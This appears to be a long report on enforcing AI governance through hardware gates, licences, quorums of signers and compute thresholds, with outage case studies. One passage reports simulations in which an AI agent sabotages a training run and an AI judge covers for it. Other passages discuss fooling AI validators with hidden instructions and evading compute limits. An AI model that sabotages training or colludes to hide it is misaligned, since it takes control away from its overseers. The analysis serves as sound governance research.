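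If a restart takes an hour, about four of the 1,000 systems are down at any moment, but about 90 are down if somebody has to investigate for a day first. With one real attack a year across all the systems, there would be roughly 36,500 false alarms for every true one. Staff would probably start restarting systems without investigating, which in effect makes the gate fail open.

If errors are independent, repeating the check before shutting down would reduce false shutdowns to about one every 270 years across all 1,000 systems. But a damaged file or a wrong clock would make the second check fail too. Repetition also doesn't stop someone from triggering a shutdown deliberately. For example, Aegis shuts an agent down after a verified breach, so anyone who can alter its policy file can stop the agent at will.

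### Other services the gate depends on

An attacker doesn't have to overload the gate itself.

| Target | If the system fails closed | If the system fails open |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | Every governed action stops | Actions go ahead unchecked |
| Policy server | Gates stop because they can't confirm the current rules | Gates use the last rules they received |
| Licence service | Chips stop as their licences run out | Chips run without a licence |
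| Revocation service | Gates reject valid keys that they can't check | Gates accept stolen keys |
| Update channel | Gates stop when an update is overdue | An old rule stays in force |

Apple's notarization service, which approves Mac software distributed outside Apple's own store, is a central approval service of this kind. In November 2026 an internal update caused a wide outage at Apple. Tsai (2026) reports in *Apple and Other Outages* that notarization stayed down for about five hours after the company had largely fixed the rest, and that the service seems to fail every week. Notarization approves each release once, so an outage delays only new releases. A chip-licence service has to renew its approvals regularly, so a long outage would also stop work already under way.

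Withholding a rule update is harder to notice. If a regulator bans agents from sending email and an attacker blocks the new rule file, the gates keep enforcing the old one. Its signature is still valid and its hash still matches, so no check fails. The attacker also doesn't need access to the gate, as they would to reinstall an old file.

The regulator can make a blocked channel detectable by signing a short hourly statement that gives the time and the number of the current rule file, even if the rules have not changed. If the statements stop arriving, the gate can raise an alarm, but it must then either stop or carry on with rules that may be out of date.

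*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a gate for AI agents in hospitals and other regulated settings. The hardware confirms the current rules every 60 seconds, and the gate relies on that approval between checks. If the gate can't renew the approval, it blocks every action. Sharma acknowledges that an attacker who can keep the network down could halt every agent in the affected area. Backup routes to the approving server would reduce this risk but not remove it.

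The 60-second limit also caps how long a withdrawn rule can stay in force. In Sharma's example, 5,000 medical agents together make 500,000 recommendations an hour, and a regulator halves the maximum dose of a cancer drug. At most about 8,200 recommendations would still follow the old maximum.

An emergency signal could cut the delay to under a second, but it would also give attackers a new target. They could trigger it repeatedly to keep the system busy, or block it to keep the old dose in force. Sharma would require a signature on each signal and accept at most one every 30 seconds. This deals with repeated triggering, and the 60-second limit still applies if somebody blocks the signal. Sharma has not yet measured the system's speed on real hardware.

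### A hostile control service

The service that manages the rules can also deny service if an attacker takes it over. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, studied SAGA, a system in which a central provider registers AI agents and decides which of them may contact each other. A *Byzantine* component is one that may do anything, including send false answers, whereas an ordinary failed component just stops. They sorted the possible attacks into six classes, three of which affect availability:

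- The provider prevents a legitimate user from joining. This can be permanent, because SAGA allows each person only one account and a corrupted registration may occupy it.
- The provider discards a user's instructions, such as an order to revoke an agent, and confirms that it has carried them out.
- The provider blocks contact between agents that the rules allow.

A discarded revocation is probably the most dangerous of these for governance, because the owner believes a rogue agent has lost access while the agent keeps working. Laws and colleagues carried out 16 attacks, six of them mainly on availability, and measured the overhead of several defences.

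| Defence | How it works | Share of normal throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Byzantine-resilient replication | Several copies of the provider must agree on each operation; with four copies, one can be malicious | About 1% |
| Monitoring | A separate program compares users' requests with the changes in the database | About 95% |
| Auditing | Users send test requests to which they know the right answer | About 85% |

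Replication is more practical than the 1% figure suggests, because agents need the provider only to set up contact, not for every message. In a simulated worldwide deployment, replication raised the provider's delay from about 0.3 seconds to 2.5 seconds, while the models' own computation took 8 to 34 seconds per task. Laws and colleagues suggest reserving replication for agents with high privileges. When one of ten groups of agents used it, the average delay was about 0.6 seconds.

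The chance that auditing catches a fault is calculated in the same way as for random sampling of data-centre traffic. An auditor who runs four tests every 15 seconds, each certain to detect a fault, has a 15% chance in the first minute of catching a provider that mishandles a random 1% of requests, and more than a 99.9% chance within an hour. But a provider that discarded only one agent's revocation would pass every test, because the tests concern other agents.

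Monitoring could catch that case because it compares every request with the database. The monitor has to wait for slow changes to arrive, and a shorter wait produces more false alarms. Laws and colleagues chose 100 milliseconds, which they calculated would effectively eliminate false alarms between the east and west coasts of the United States. The monitor detected every attack they injected. They propose restoring the provider from a trusted copy after a single confirmed detection, so even a very low rate of false alarms would matter at scale.

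### The certificate that disabled Firefox add-ons

Since 2015, after serious problems with malicious add-ons, Mozilla has required a signature on every add-on, a small program that extends its Firefox browser. Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) explains that nearly all of more than 15,000 add-ons relied on one intermediate certificate, which linked their signatures to Mozilla's root key. The certificate expired just after 1 a.m. UTC on 4 May 2019. Firefox failed closed, disabling add-ons over the next 24 hours as each browser ran its daily check, even though the add-ons were no less safe than before.

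Saint-Andre and Miller (2019) found in *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* that Mozilla's staff knew the intermediate certificate was going to expire and had already generated a replacement. The teams that ran the signing systems believed that Firefox didn't check expiry dates. The teams responsible for the browser's checks knew that it ignored the expiry dates on the add-ons' own certificates, but might not have realised that it still checked the date on the intermediate one. The testing teams didn't know that this case needed testing.

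Mozilla first sent a temporary fix that stopped browsers from rechecking their add-ons, which kept add-ons working in browsers that had not yet run the check. It then needed the root key to sign a new intermediate certificate. The key was in an offline hardware security module, so an engineer had to drive to the secure site. Several attempts produced the wrong certificate, and each took an hour or two to test. Keeping the root key offline protects it well against theft, but it made the outage longer.

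The final certificate had the same name and public key as the expired one, which made the existing signatures valid again without any change to the add-ons. Mozilla began distributing it in less than nine hours, and most users had it 6 to 12 hours later. The distribution system, built for research studies, didn't reach Android users or people who had opted out of studies. Some users also lost data stored by their add-ons.

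Mozilla concluded that it needed a way to send updates quickly even when everything else was down. Saint-Andre and Miller also recommended setting the clocks on some test machines to future dates, a precaution that any operator of an enforcement gate could copy with little effort.

Expiry dates continued to cause problems. A Mozilla root certificate expired on 14 March 2025, and *Update Firefox to prevent add-ons issues from root certificate expiration* warned users of Firefox versions before 128, or before 115.13 in the long-term support line, to update. Mozilla then found a bug that affected some older extensions even on updated browsers. Born's Tech and Windows World's *EX1464935* (2026) reports that error messages during a Microsoft 365 outage in August 2026 suggested that Microsoft had let a certificate expire, though Microsoft had confirmed only an outage.

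### The policy change that stopped Google Cloud

Google's Service Control checks requests to its cloud services against policies and usage limits. On 29 May 2025, Google added a new check that had a bug. Engineers released the code region by region, but the faulty part would run only after a certain kind of policy change, so the gradual release didn't reveal the bug. The code had an emergency off switch, according to a copy of Google's report posted by Ventrata, a customer, but lacked proper error handling.

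On 12 June a policy change with blank fields entered Google's system and spread worldwide within seconds. Willison (2025) quotes Google's explanation that the blank fields made the checking program crash repeatedly in every region. The outage lasted three hours, according to Google (2025), and Cyber Security News reported that it affected more than 60 products, including Gmail and Google Drive.

Google had released the code gradually but not the policy data. Designers of AI gates face the same problem. Fast rule updates leave agents less time to act under an old rule, but they also spread mistakes faster. An operator could try each new rule file on a few gates for several minutes before sending it to the rest, which would be long enough to expose an immediate crash like Google's.

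Cyber Security News reports that Google promised to make Service Control fail open, so that requests would still go through if an individual check failed. Failing open is reasonable for usage limits, because an unchecked request may only use up some computing time. It would be a bad choice for a gate that unlocks model weights, because nobody can recall the weights once they have leaked.

Enforcement tools can also go down along with the services they supervise. On 12 November 2026 a Windows defect made gateway servers for Microsoft's email service unresponsive. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists Defender, Purview and Intune among the affected services. Companies use these tools to detect attacks, control data and manage devices. Planned maintenance and redirected traffic had coincided with peak hours in North America, a combination Microsoft says its systems can normally handle.

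An alarm that depends on a failed service fails open, because people carry on as if nothing were wrong. Okunytė (2026) reports in *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital* that 15 guests at a German theme park hotel were injured after a Microsoft outage blocked chlorine alerts. A gate's alarms therefore need a second route that doesn't rely on the same provider.

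### Between stopping and carrying on

A gate can keep working through a short outage by storing its last approval locally and using it until that approval expires. If the gate tries to renew the approval every minute, new rules normally arrive within about a minute, even if the approval lasts much longer. The expiry time matters only when an attack or a fault blocks the connection. The table applies this to Sharma's medical agents and an outage as long as Google's.

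| How long an approval lasts | Time halted in a three-hour outage | Most actions under a withdrawn rule if somebody blocks updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | About 3 hours | About 8,300 |
| 1 hour | About 2 hours | 500,000 |
| 4 hours | None | 2 million |
| 1 day | None | 12 million |

The best expiry time depends on the action. A hospital might let agents look up records for a day without a connection, but require an approval less than a minute old before they change a dose. This is a *degraded mode*, in which low-risk work continues and dangerous work stops. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* similarly proposes holding an action while information is missing, and says a system must never silently treat "unknown" as "allow" for irreversible, high-risk operations.

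A *grace period* lets a system run for a limited time after its approval expires. If each outage started a new grace period, an attacker could cause one short outage after another and keep the system running unchecked. Operators can prevent this by limiting total grace time per month and requiring a full check before restoring the allowance. The gate should also record what happens during the grace period for later review.

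Even when a system has to stop, cutting the power may be the wrong way to do it. A car that stops dead on a motorway is a hazard, and so is a medical device that switches off during treatment. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* therefore recommends switching such systems to a tested backup controller or a restricted mode. In finance, cancelling a transaction or withdrawing the agent's access may be enough. The proposal is conceptual, and nobody has built or tested it.

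The backup must not depend on the service that failed. A car could use a simple onboard controller to pull over without authorization from a server. Training runs are easier to stop safely, because the developer can save the weights and resume later. Failing closed is therefore more acceptable for a limit on training than for a limit on chips that already serve hospitals.

Chip licences involve the same compromise over longer periods. If a licence lasts 90 days and the owner can renew it from day 60, the licence service can be down for almost 30 days without stopping any chip whose owner renews as soon as possible. But a regulator who decided to pause AI training might have to wait up to 90 days for the last licences to run out.

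### Licences as a lever over other states

A system that can quickly stop an AI model when it starts to behave dangerously can also be used to disrupt normal work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An intruder or disgruntled employee who could issue a false order could disrupt the company's work just as quickly.

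When one state cuts off service to another, the person giving the order may be fully authorised. Suppose a country's banks and hospitals run on imported chips whose licences a foreign regulator must renew regularly. In a trade dispute, the regulator's government could threaten to withhold renewals. It wouldn't have to send a shutdown command or break any rule, and it could blame the delay on paperwork. Ansari lists concerns about sovereignty among the main threats to governing AI through computing power.

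Buyers already worry that their chips could be disabled remotely. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chips. In August, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a post against putting backdoors and kill switches in chips, saying they would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this position, since customers who fear a shutdown may buy from someone else. But the security argument doesn't depend on that interest, because a key that could disable a country's chips would be an obvious target for a hostile state.

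One reply to buyers is that no single government has to control the licences. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a quorum of states could hold the power to change FlexHEG's rules, and a quorum could also control licences. If *k* of *n* states must sign each licence, *n* − *k* + 1 states would have to refuse to cut a country off.

| Signatures needed | Refusals that cut a buyer off | States that could wrongly approve a dangerous run |
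|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 |

Sharing approval among states reassures a buyer only if those states are politically independent of one another. If three of five are close allies, they can still cut the buyer off under a three-of-five rule. Giving the buyer a seat helps, but it still needs other states to sign. Longer licences would give the buyer more time to find other chips, but would also make a pause slower in an emergency. If the states can't agree, the licences run out even though nobody intended to cut the buyer off.

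## Collusion and deadlock among those who authorise changes

If one official could change a rule file alone, anyone who bribed, threatened or deceived that official could change it too. Designers therefore divide the power to change rules and keys among several people, organisations or machines, and require a quorum of them to sign. A harmful change can still pass if enough signers collude or are compromised by the same attacker. The quorum requirement can also block a necessary change, such as the replacement of a broken signature algorithm, if too few signers remain able and willing to sign.

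### How many signatures to require

Suppose five officials hold one key each and any three can approve a change. If each key has a 2% chance of compromise in a year, independently of the others, the chance that an attacker gets at least three is

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.008%,

or about one in 13,000. Officials also lose keys. The table assumes that this too happens to each key with a 2% chance a year.

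| Signatures needed | Chance of forgery | Chance of deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 9.6% | 0.0000003% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.38% | 0.00008% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.008% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00008% | 0.38% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0000003% | 9.6% |

Going from three signatures to four cuts the chance of forgery about a hundredfold but makes deadlock about fifty times likelier.

These figures depend heavily on the keys being compromised independently. All five keys might be stored in the same model of security module, or belong to employees of one company. If a shared fault has a 0.5% chance of exposing every key in a year, the chance of forgery under the three-signature rule rises from 0.008% to about 0.51%. Requiring a fourth signature then lowers it only to 0.50%, so buying the modules from different makers would probably reduce the risk more.

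Compromises also accumulate if nobody replaces the keys. Over five years, each key's chance of compromise grows to 9.6%, and the chance that an attacker holds three of them to 0.76%, about a hundred times the one-year figure.

Backups make a higher threshold more practical. If each official keeps a second copy of the key somewhere else, a thief has two targets, so the annual chance of compromise roughly doubles to 4%. But the official loses the key only if both copies disappear, and the chance of that is 0.04% if the losses are independent. A four-of-five rule with backups then has a 0.0012% chance of forgery and a 0.00016% chance of deadlock, both lower than for three-of-five without backups.

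### A lost key and two misled signers

The International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members design schemes of this kind, had to void its election in November 2025. Three trustees each held part of the key needed to decrypt the result, and the system required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports that one trustee permanently lost their part. If the system had required only two parts, the other trustees could still have decrypted the result, but any two trustees could also have decrypted individual votes.

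IACR could repeat the vote, and it lists a second run lasting until 20 December. A regulator that lost the quorum needed to use a key fixed in the hardware of AI chips could not start again so easily.

A low approval threshold helped an attacker take over the administrative controls of the cryptocurrency exchange Drift in April 2026. The attacker misled two of the five members of Drift's security council into signing approvals in advance. The security firm BlockSec (2026) puts the loss at about $285 million and notes that the approvals stayed valid indefinitely, which gave the attacker weeks to prepare. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) attributes the theft to North Korean actors who exploited people's trust. The two signers' mistakes were not independent, because the same attacker was working to produce both.

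If one of five keyholders is corrupt and willing to sign, an attacker under a three-of-five rule needs only two of the other four keys. If each key has an independent 2% chance of being compromised in a year, the corrupt keyholder raises the annual chance of forgery from 0.008% to 0.23%, about a thirtyfold increase. A search for stolen keys would not expose this keyholder, who signs with their own key. But to get the other two signatures from colleagues, the keyholder has to persuade or deceive them, and either could report the attempt.

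### Two quorums for two different rules

A dishonest member can also sign two conflicting changes and show each to different people. *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance using Trusted Execution Environment* (2021) gives an example with three members who decide by majority. The dishonest member, A, tells B that it supports one proposal and C that it supports another. B and C each count two votes out of three, so they carry out different decisions.

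Larger quorums prevent this by overlapping, as with the witnesses to a public log. Two quorums of *q* members, drawn from a panel of *N*, share at least 2*q* − *N* members, and an honest one among them will not sign both changes. The proof in *Orcaella* (2026), a protocol that keeps copies of a system in agreement, relies on this. With *f* faulty members, the panel therefore needs

2*q* − *N* > *f*.

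It must also be able to reach a quorum when the faulty members refuse to sign, so

*q* ≤ *N* − *f*.

Both conditions can hold only if *N* is at least 3*f* + 1. The survey *SoK* (2025) gives the same limit for PBFT, a well-known 1999 protocol.

Aegis fails the first condition. Any three of its five AI validators can approve a change to the governed agent's ethical weightings. Mazzocchetti writes that the panel stays safe with up to (*N* − 1)/3 faulty members, rounded down, which is one in a panel of five. But two quorums of three may share only one member, and that member may be the faulty one. Validators A and B could approve one amendment while C and D approve a conflicting one. If E is faulty and signs both, each amendment has three valid signatures, even though each honest validator signed only once.

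A quorum of three would be enough for a panel of four, but a panel of five needs a quorum of four. Any two quorums then share at least three members, and the four honest validators can still pass an amendment if the fifth refuses to vote. The larger quorum would make amendments harder to pass. In a session that Mazzocchetti recorded, three validators approved a change and one recused itself, so a quorum of four would have blocked it.

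It also could not tolerate a second absence. A panel that must tolerate one dishonest validator and another that has crashed needs six members and a quorum of four.

A ledger that fixes a single order of votes would be another way to prevent conflicting amendments. Each vote would name the version of the policy it amends. The first amendment to collect three votes would create a new version, and later votes to amend the old version would not count. Everyone could also see that E had voted twice. Aegis already keeps a hash-chained log, which could serve this purpose if every validator and gate had to use the same copy. Somebody must still decide the order, and if the ledger's operators do so by voting, the same arithmetic applies to their votes.

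Trusted hardware can provide part of this ordering. In the 2021 design, a protected counter numbers each member's messages, and honest members reject a message if an earlier number is missing. A dishonest member can't give two different messages the same number, so if it sends them to different members, there will be a visible gap in the numbering. The panel then needs only 2*f* + 1 members, so five validators with a quorum of three could tolerate two faulty ones. *uBFT* (2022) states that this saving requires a trusted component that may crash but will never give false output. After TEE.fail, that is risky to assume when a member owns the machine the component runs on.

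Neither a ledger nor a larger overlap stops a full quorum from openly approving a harmful amendment. Aegis changes the panel's membership every 10,000 decisions to make capture harder. This hinders an attacker who takes a long time to corrupt particular validators, but it could help a faction that already controls part of the pool. Suppose the system draws each panel at random from a large pool in which 20% of the validators are corrupt. The corrupt validators would hold at least three of the five seats in 5.8% of panels, and the chance of this happening at least once in 50 panels is about 95%. A regulator should therefore screen the whole pool as carefully as it would a permanent panel.

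### Validators that make the same mistakes

AI validators can approve the same bad change without any collusion, because models trained on similar data tend to make similar errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families, which judged how short texts relate to each other. If *k* judges have an average correlation *r* between their errors, their votes are worth about

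*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes and a panel of five about two. However many judges with this correlation somebody added, the total could never exceed 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's unanimous answers were wrong 9% of the time. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data, found a similar pattern, with 21 judge configurations equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so using different providers reduces the correlation but leaves much of it.

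These tasks are quite unlike approving a rule change. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) reports a closer test, in which AI validators reviewed agents' proposed changes to cloud systems. Some of the changes were dangerous only in context, such as deleting the only usable backup of a database.

| Reviewer | Unsafe changes approved |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% |
| One AI agent checking its own proposal | 18.5% |
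| Quorum using one model | 21.0% |
| Quorum using different models and roles, with vetoes | 0.3% |

The quorum that used one model was no better than the single agent, and the small difference between them could be due to chance. The diverse quorum approved only about 2 of 600 unsafe proposals. Both its different models and its validators' specialist roles, such as security auditor or database administrator, contributed to this result. When He and Yu replaced the roles with generic instructions, unsafe approvals rose to 14.8%.

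He and Yu also simulated fully correlated errors among the validators, which raised the diverse quorum's rate from 0.3% to 8.4%. They wrote the scenarios themselves from templates, so the rates in real use could be quite different. An attacker would also look for inputs that fool all the validators at once, such as malicious instructions hidden in the evidence they review.

Models can also share a motive. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes simulations by Anthropic in which an AI agent sabotaged a training run it opposed. An AI judge reviewed the record and declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. A second model with different evidence might still have reached the same decision, which is a good reason to include people or fixed rules among the reviewers.

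### When the colluders hold enough of the system

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) divides power among branches, much as a constitution does. AI agents with different owners write the working rules as programs on a blockchain, software carries them out, and people judge disputes and punish the owners of misbehaving agents. The agents can't change the founding rules, and a human panel can freeze an agent suspected of misconduct.

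Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that the design has no defence if most of the agents are hostile and an attacker has also compromised the human branch. The agents then pass harmful rules, the software enforces them, and nobody intervenes. Ruan and Zhang conclude that the system needs at least one honest branch. By their own account, though, the software could be working perfectly in this scenario, so two corrupt branches seem to be enough to defeat the system.

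AgentCity tries to detect collusion by looking for agents that rank proposals in suspiciously similar ways, but Ruan and Zhang concede that it may miss a small group or one that coordinates only on important votes. Their planned test uses five agents that submit identical rankings, which they describe as the easiest case to detect. They also warn that one compromised model provider could corrupt every agent that uses its model. Using several providers limits this risk, though Kohli's results suggest that the providers' models would still share many errors.

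### Several governments approving a training run

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes dividing a "start switch" for the largest AI training runs among several parties, who would use digital votes and vetoes to decide how much computing power a run may use. The paper calls the idea speculative and compares it to nuclear weapon locks that need more than one authorised person to open. The comparison is imperfect because the people who unlock a weapon normally serve the same government, whereas rival governments sharing a start switch may refuse a run for reasons unrelated to safety.

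Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could require a licence signed by any one of a set of governments, by a majority, or by all of them. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would instead have government inspectors approve runs above a monitored threshold. A technical body could approve small changes to the training procedure in advance, so that each one wouldn't need a new decision, and could pause a run that showed worrying behaviour.

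Ansari found no prototype of cryptographic approval by several parties. Open questions include who chooses the signatories, how they manage their keys, and what happens when one doesn't respond. Even willing governments will sometimes miss a deadline. If each of five governments has a 95% chance of replying in time, a run that needs all five signatures gets them 77% of the time. Requiring only four signatures raises this to 98%.

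The designers also have to decide how to treat a government that doesn't respond. If every signature is required and silence counts as refusal, one absent government can block every run. Treating silence as consent lets anyone who can cut a government's connection gain its vote, and the developer may have a motive to do so. Lowering the quorum after a deadline has a similar weakness. A deputy key, held by the same government on a separate network, avoids these problems but adds another key to protect.

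Silence should probably count as refusal when the request is to start a run, because a delay mainly costs money while a dangerous model may do lasting harm. Pausing a run should have a lower approval threshold, since a pause is easy to reverse. Ansari notes that proposals to require agreement from several states before anyone disables chips are still conceptual.

### Making collusion harder to hide

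No threshold can rule out collusion, because a quorum that can make a good change can also make a bad one. Requiring a quorum still helps in the way DeBardeleben says independent checks do, by "making silent unilateral failure harder and coordinated failure more expensive". A lone official can no longer change a rule in secret, and conspirators have to recruit people who may refuse, talk or keep evidence.

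A public waiting period strengthens this effect. If a change takes effect a week after the quorum signs it, the remaining members, auditors and other governments have time to object, and a misled signer may notice the mistake. Such a delay might have exposed the Drift takeover before the money was gone. Letting any one member cancel a change during that week would give every member a veto, so a panel of five might require two members to agree to cancel.

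Urgent repairs can't always wait a week. A five-member panel could let any four members approve a change that takes effect after a week, or all five approve one that takes effect immediately. An attacker who wanted to avoid the wait would need all five keys, while losing one key would delay an urgent repair but not prevent it.

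## Rules that stop fitting the world

Technical enforcement can fail even when the keys are safe, the records are complete and the validators are honest. Every check passes and nobody breaks the rule, but the harm it was meant to prevent still happens. Sharma acknowledges a small version of this problem in the proposed gate for hospital agents. The gate checks only that an action has a permitted form, so it lets through harmful actions that have one, and the log records them as compliant.

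This failure has three causes:

- The measured quantity stops tracking the danger, as training compute can when methods improve.
- The terms of the rule lose their reference. A rule may require a test for each new "model", while the developer adjusts one system every week and nobody can say when it becomes a new model.
- The aims or institutions behind the rule change. A government may repeal a reporting duty while chips built to enforce it are still running.

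An ageing signature algorithm is a different problem, because it breaks the checks themselves. Here the checks still work, so they give no warning.

### Two compute thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Article 51(3) allows updates to the threshold, but Ansari described it as static in April 2026 and notes that the Act has no formula for adjusting it automatically.

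The line has been backed by penalties since 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

The United States had a similar rule for only 15 months. An executive order issued in October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and it also covered companies hosting very large computing clusters. The next president revoked it in January 2025. Chips with the reporting requirement built into their circuitry would still be enforcing it now.

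The EU's aims have shifted too. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted amendments to the Act amid talk of simplification and competitiveness. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments gained time but did not fix the rules. In *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European Parliament expects the Act to take full effect in 2028, four years after its publication.

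### How far a fixed line drifts in four years

Suppose the largest training run uses exactly 10²⁵ operations when the rule begins. If frontier training compute doubles every six months, the largest run after *t* years uses

10²⁵ × 2^(2*t*)

operations. Better methods meanwhile make each ability cheaper to train. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, an ability that first took 10²⁵ operations takes

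10²⁵ × 2^(−1.5*t*).

| Years | Line as a share of the largest run | Operations needed for the original ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 1/4 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1/16 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 1/64 | 4.4 × 10²³ |
| 4 | 1/256 | 1.6 × 10²³ |

After four years, the developer of an ordinary model trained with a hundredth of the frontier's compute would have to meet the duties for systemic risk. Another developer could use 1/64 of the threshold compute to build a model with the level of ability that originally worried the legislators, and would have none of those duties.

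Both rates are uncertain. Ansari takes the six-month doubling time from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and growth may have slowed since then. But even if doubling took a year, the line would fall to 1/16 of the frontier in four years.

The eight-month halving is also a 2024 estimate, from the research group Epoch AI. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, compares it with two later estimates. A study of open models found a gain of about three times a year, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about four. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* also uses three times a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16 to 60 times a year, based on the model that reached each score on a capability index with the least training compute.

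| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed for an ability after four years | Time until an ability that took 10²⁶ operations takes 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times (halving every eight months) | 1/64 | 27 months |
| 3 times | 1/81 | 25 months |
| 4 times | 1/256 | 20 months |
| 16 times | 1/65,536 | 10 months |
| 60 times | 1/13 million | 7 months |

The highest figures rest partly on subjective weights and cannot be assumed to hold for four years. They may also include what later developers gain by copying stronger models. But the speed at which those developers catch up is what matters to a regulator, because it determines when a known ability falls below the regulatory threshold.

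Small experiments give a much lower rate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, that is about 44 times in six years, or 1.9 times a year. But Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones, where they help little, so the true rate at the frontier could be higher.

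A strong model can be trained with far less compute than the EU's threshold. In September 2026, the developer Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that it had matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. It used about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, around half of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Magic then used ten times as much compute and beat every open base model on tests of text prediction. This larger run cost about $4 million and used about a sixth of the compute at the EU's threshold.

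### A limit on prediction instead of compute

A regulator could instead measure what training achieves. Before developers teach a model to follow instructions or solve problems, they train it to predict text, a stage called pretraining. *Pretraining loss* measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The tester takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability, repeats this for every token (a word or word fragment), and averages the results. This average is also called log-perplexity, and a lower value means better prediction.

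In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed using this measure in shared safety standards. Developers would agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements and not cross a limit until they could monitor their models better. Pachocki expects major new abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, where the model gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 50%.

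The evaluation organisation METR analysed the 13 models in the record. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, models would pass through Pachocki's window in about seven weeks, which would leave little time to negotiate a limit.

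The pseudonymous writer gw (2026) offers a less dramatic reading in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, so the sudden fall may be a one-time catch-up as it fixed the problems and applied two years of research at once. This is plausible, and it would mean the new rate won't last. That wouldn't help a fixed rule much, because one large jump can make it obsolete just as a steady trend can.

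The record gives no compute figures, so it doesn't show how fast a compute threshold drifts. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute. A faster fall in loss could come from better methods, larger training runs or both. OpenAI also used a small test set, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a concern that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

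A loss limit has an advantage over a compute limit because it still applies when better methods let a developer reach the same loss with a fiftieth of the compute, as Magic's did. But loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. Mowshowitz similarly finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart.

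In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and welcomed shared measures, but warned of drawbacks. According to Lorica's summary of two of them, a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and developers could use the waiting time to find better ways of training. The limit would then help break the link between loss and capability that justified it.

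A unit of measurement can also stop being comparable between developers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one developer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their models have losses per token of 0.70 and 0.56. At OpenAI's recent rate, that gap would look like almost 11 months of progress. Dividing the total by the number of characters would remove this difference, but the developers would still have to agree on a secret test set that none of them had trained on.

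### Four ways around a compute limit

A developer can also stay under a compute threshold on purpose. Ansari summarises four loopholes identified by Pistillo and Villalobos.

| Loophole | Why the threshold misses it |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | A developer improves a finished model with a little extra training, typically less than 1% of the original compute |
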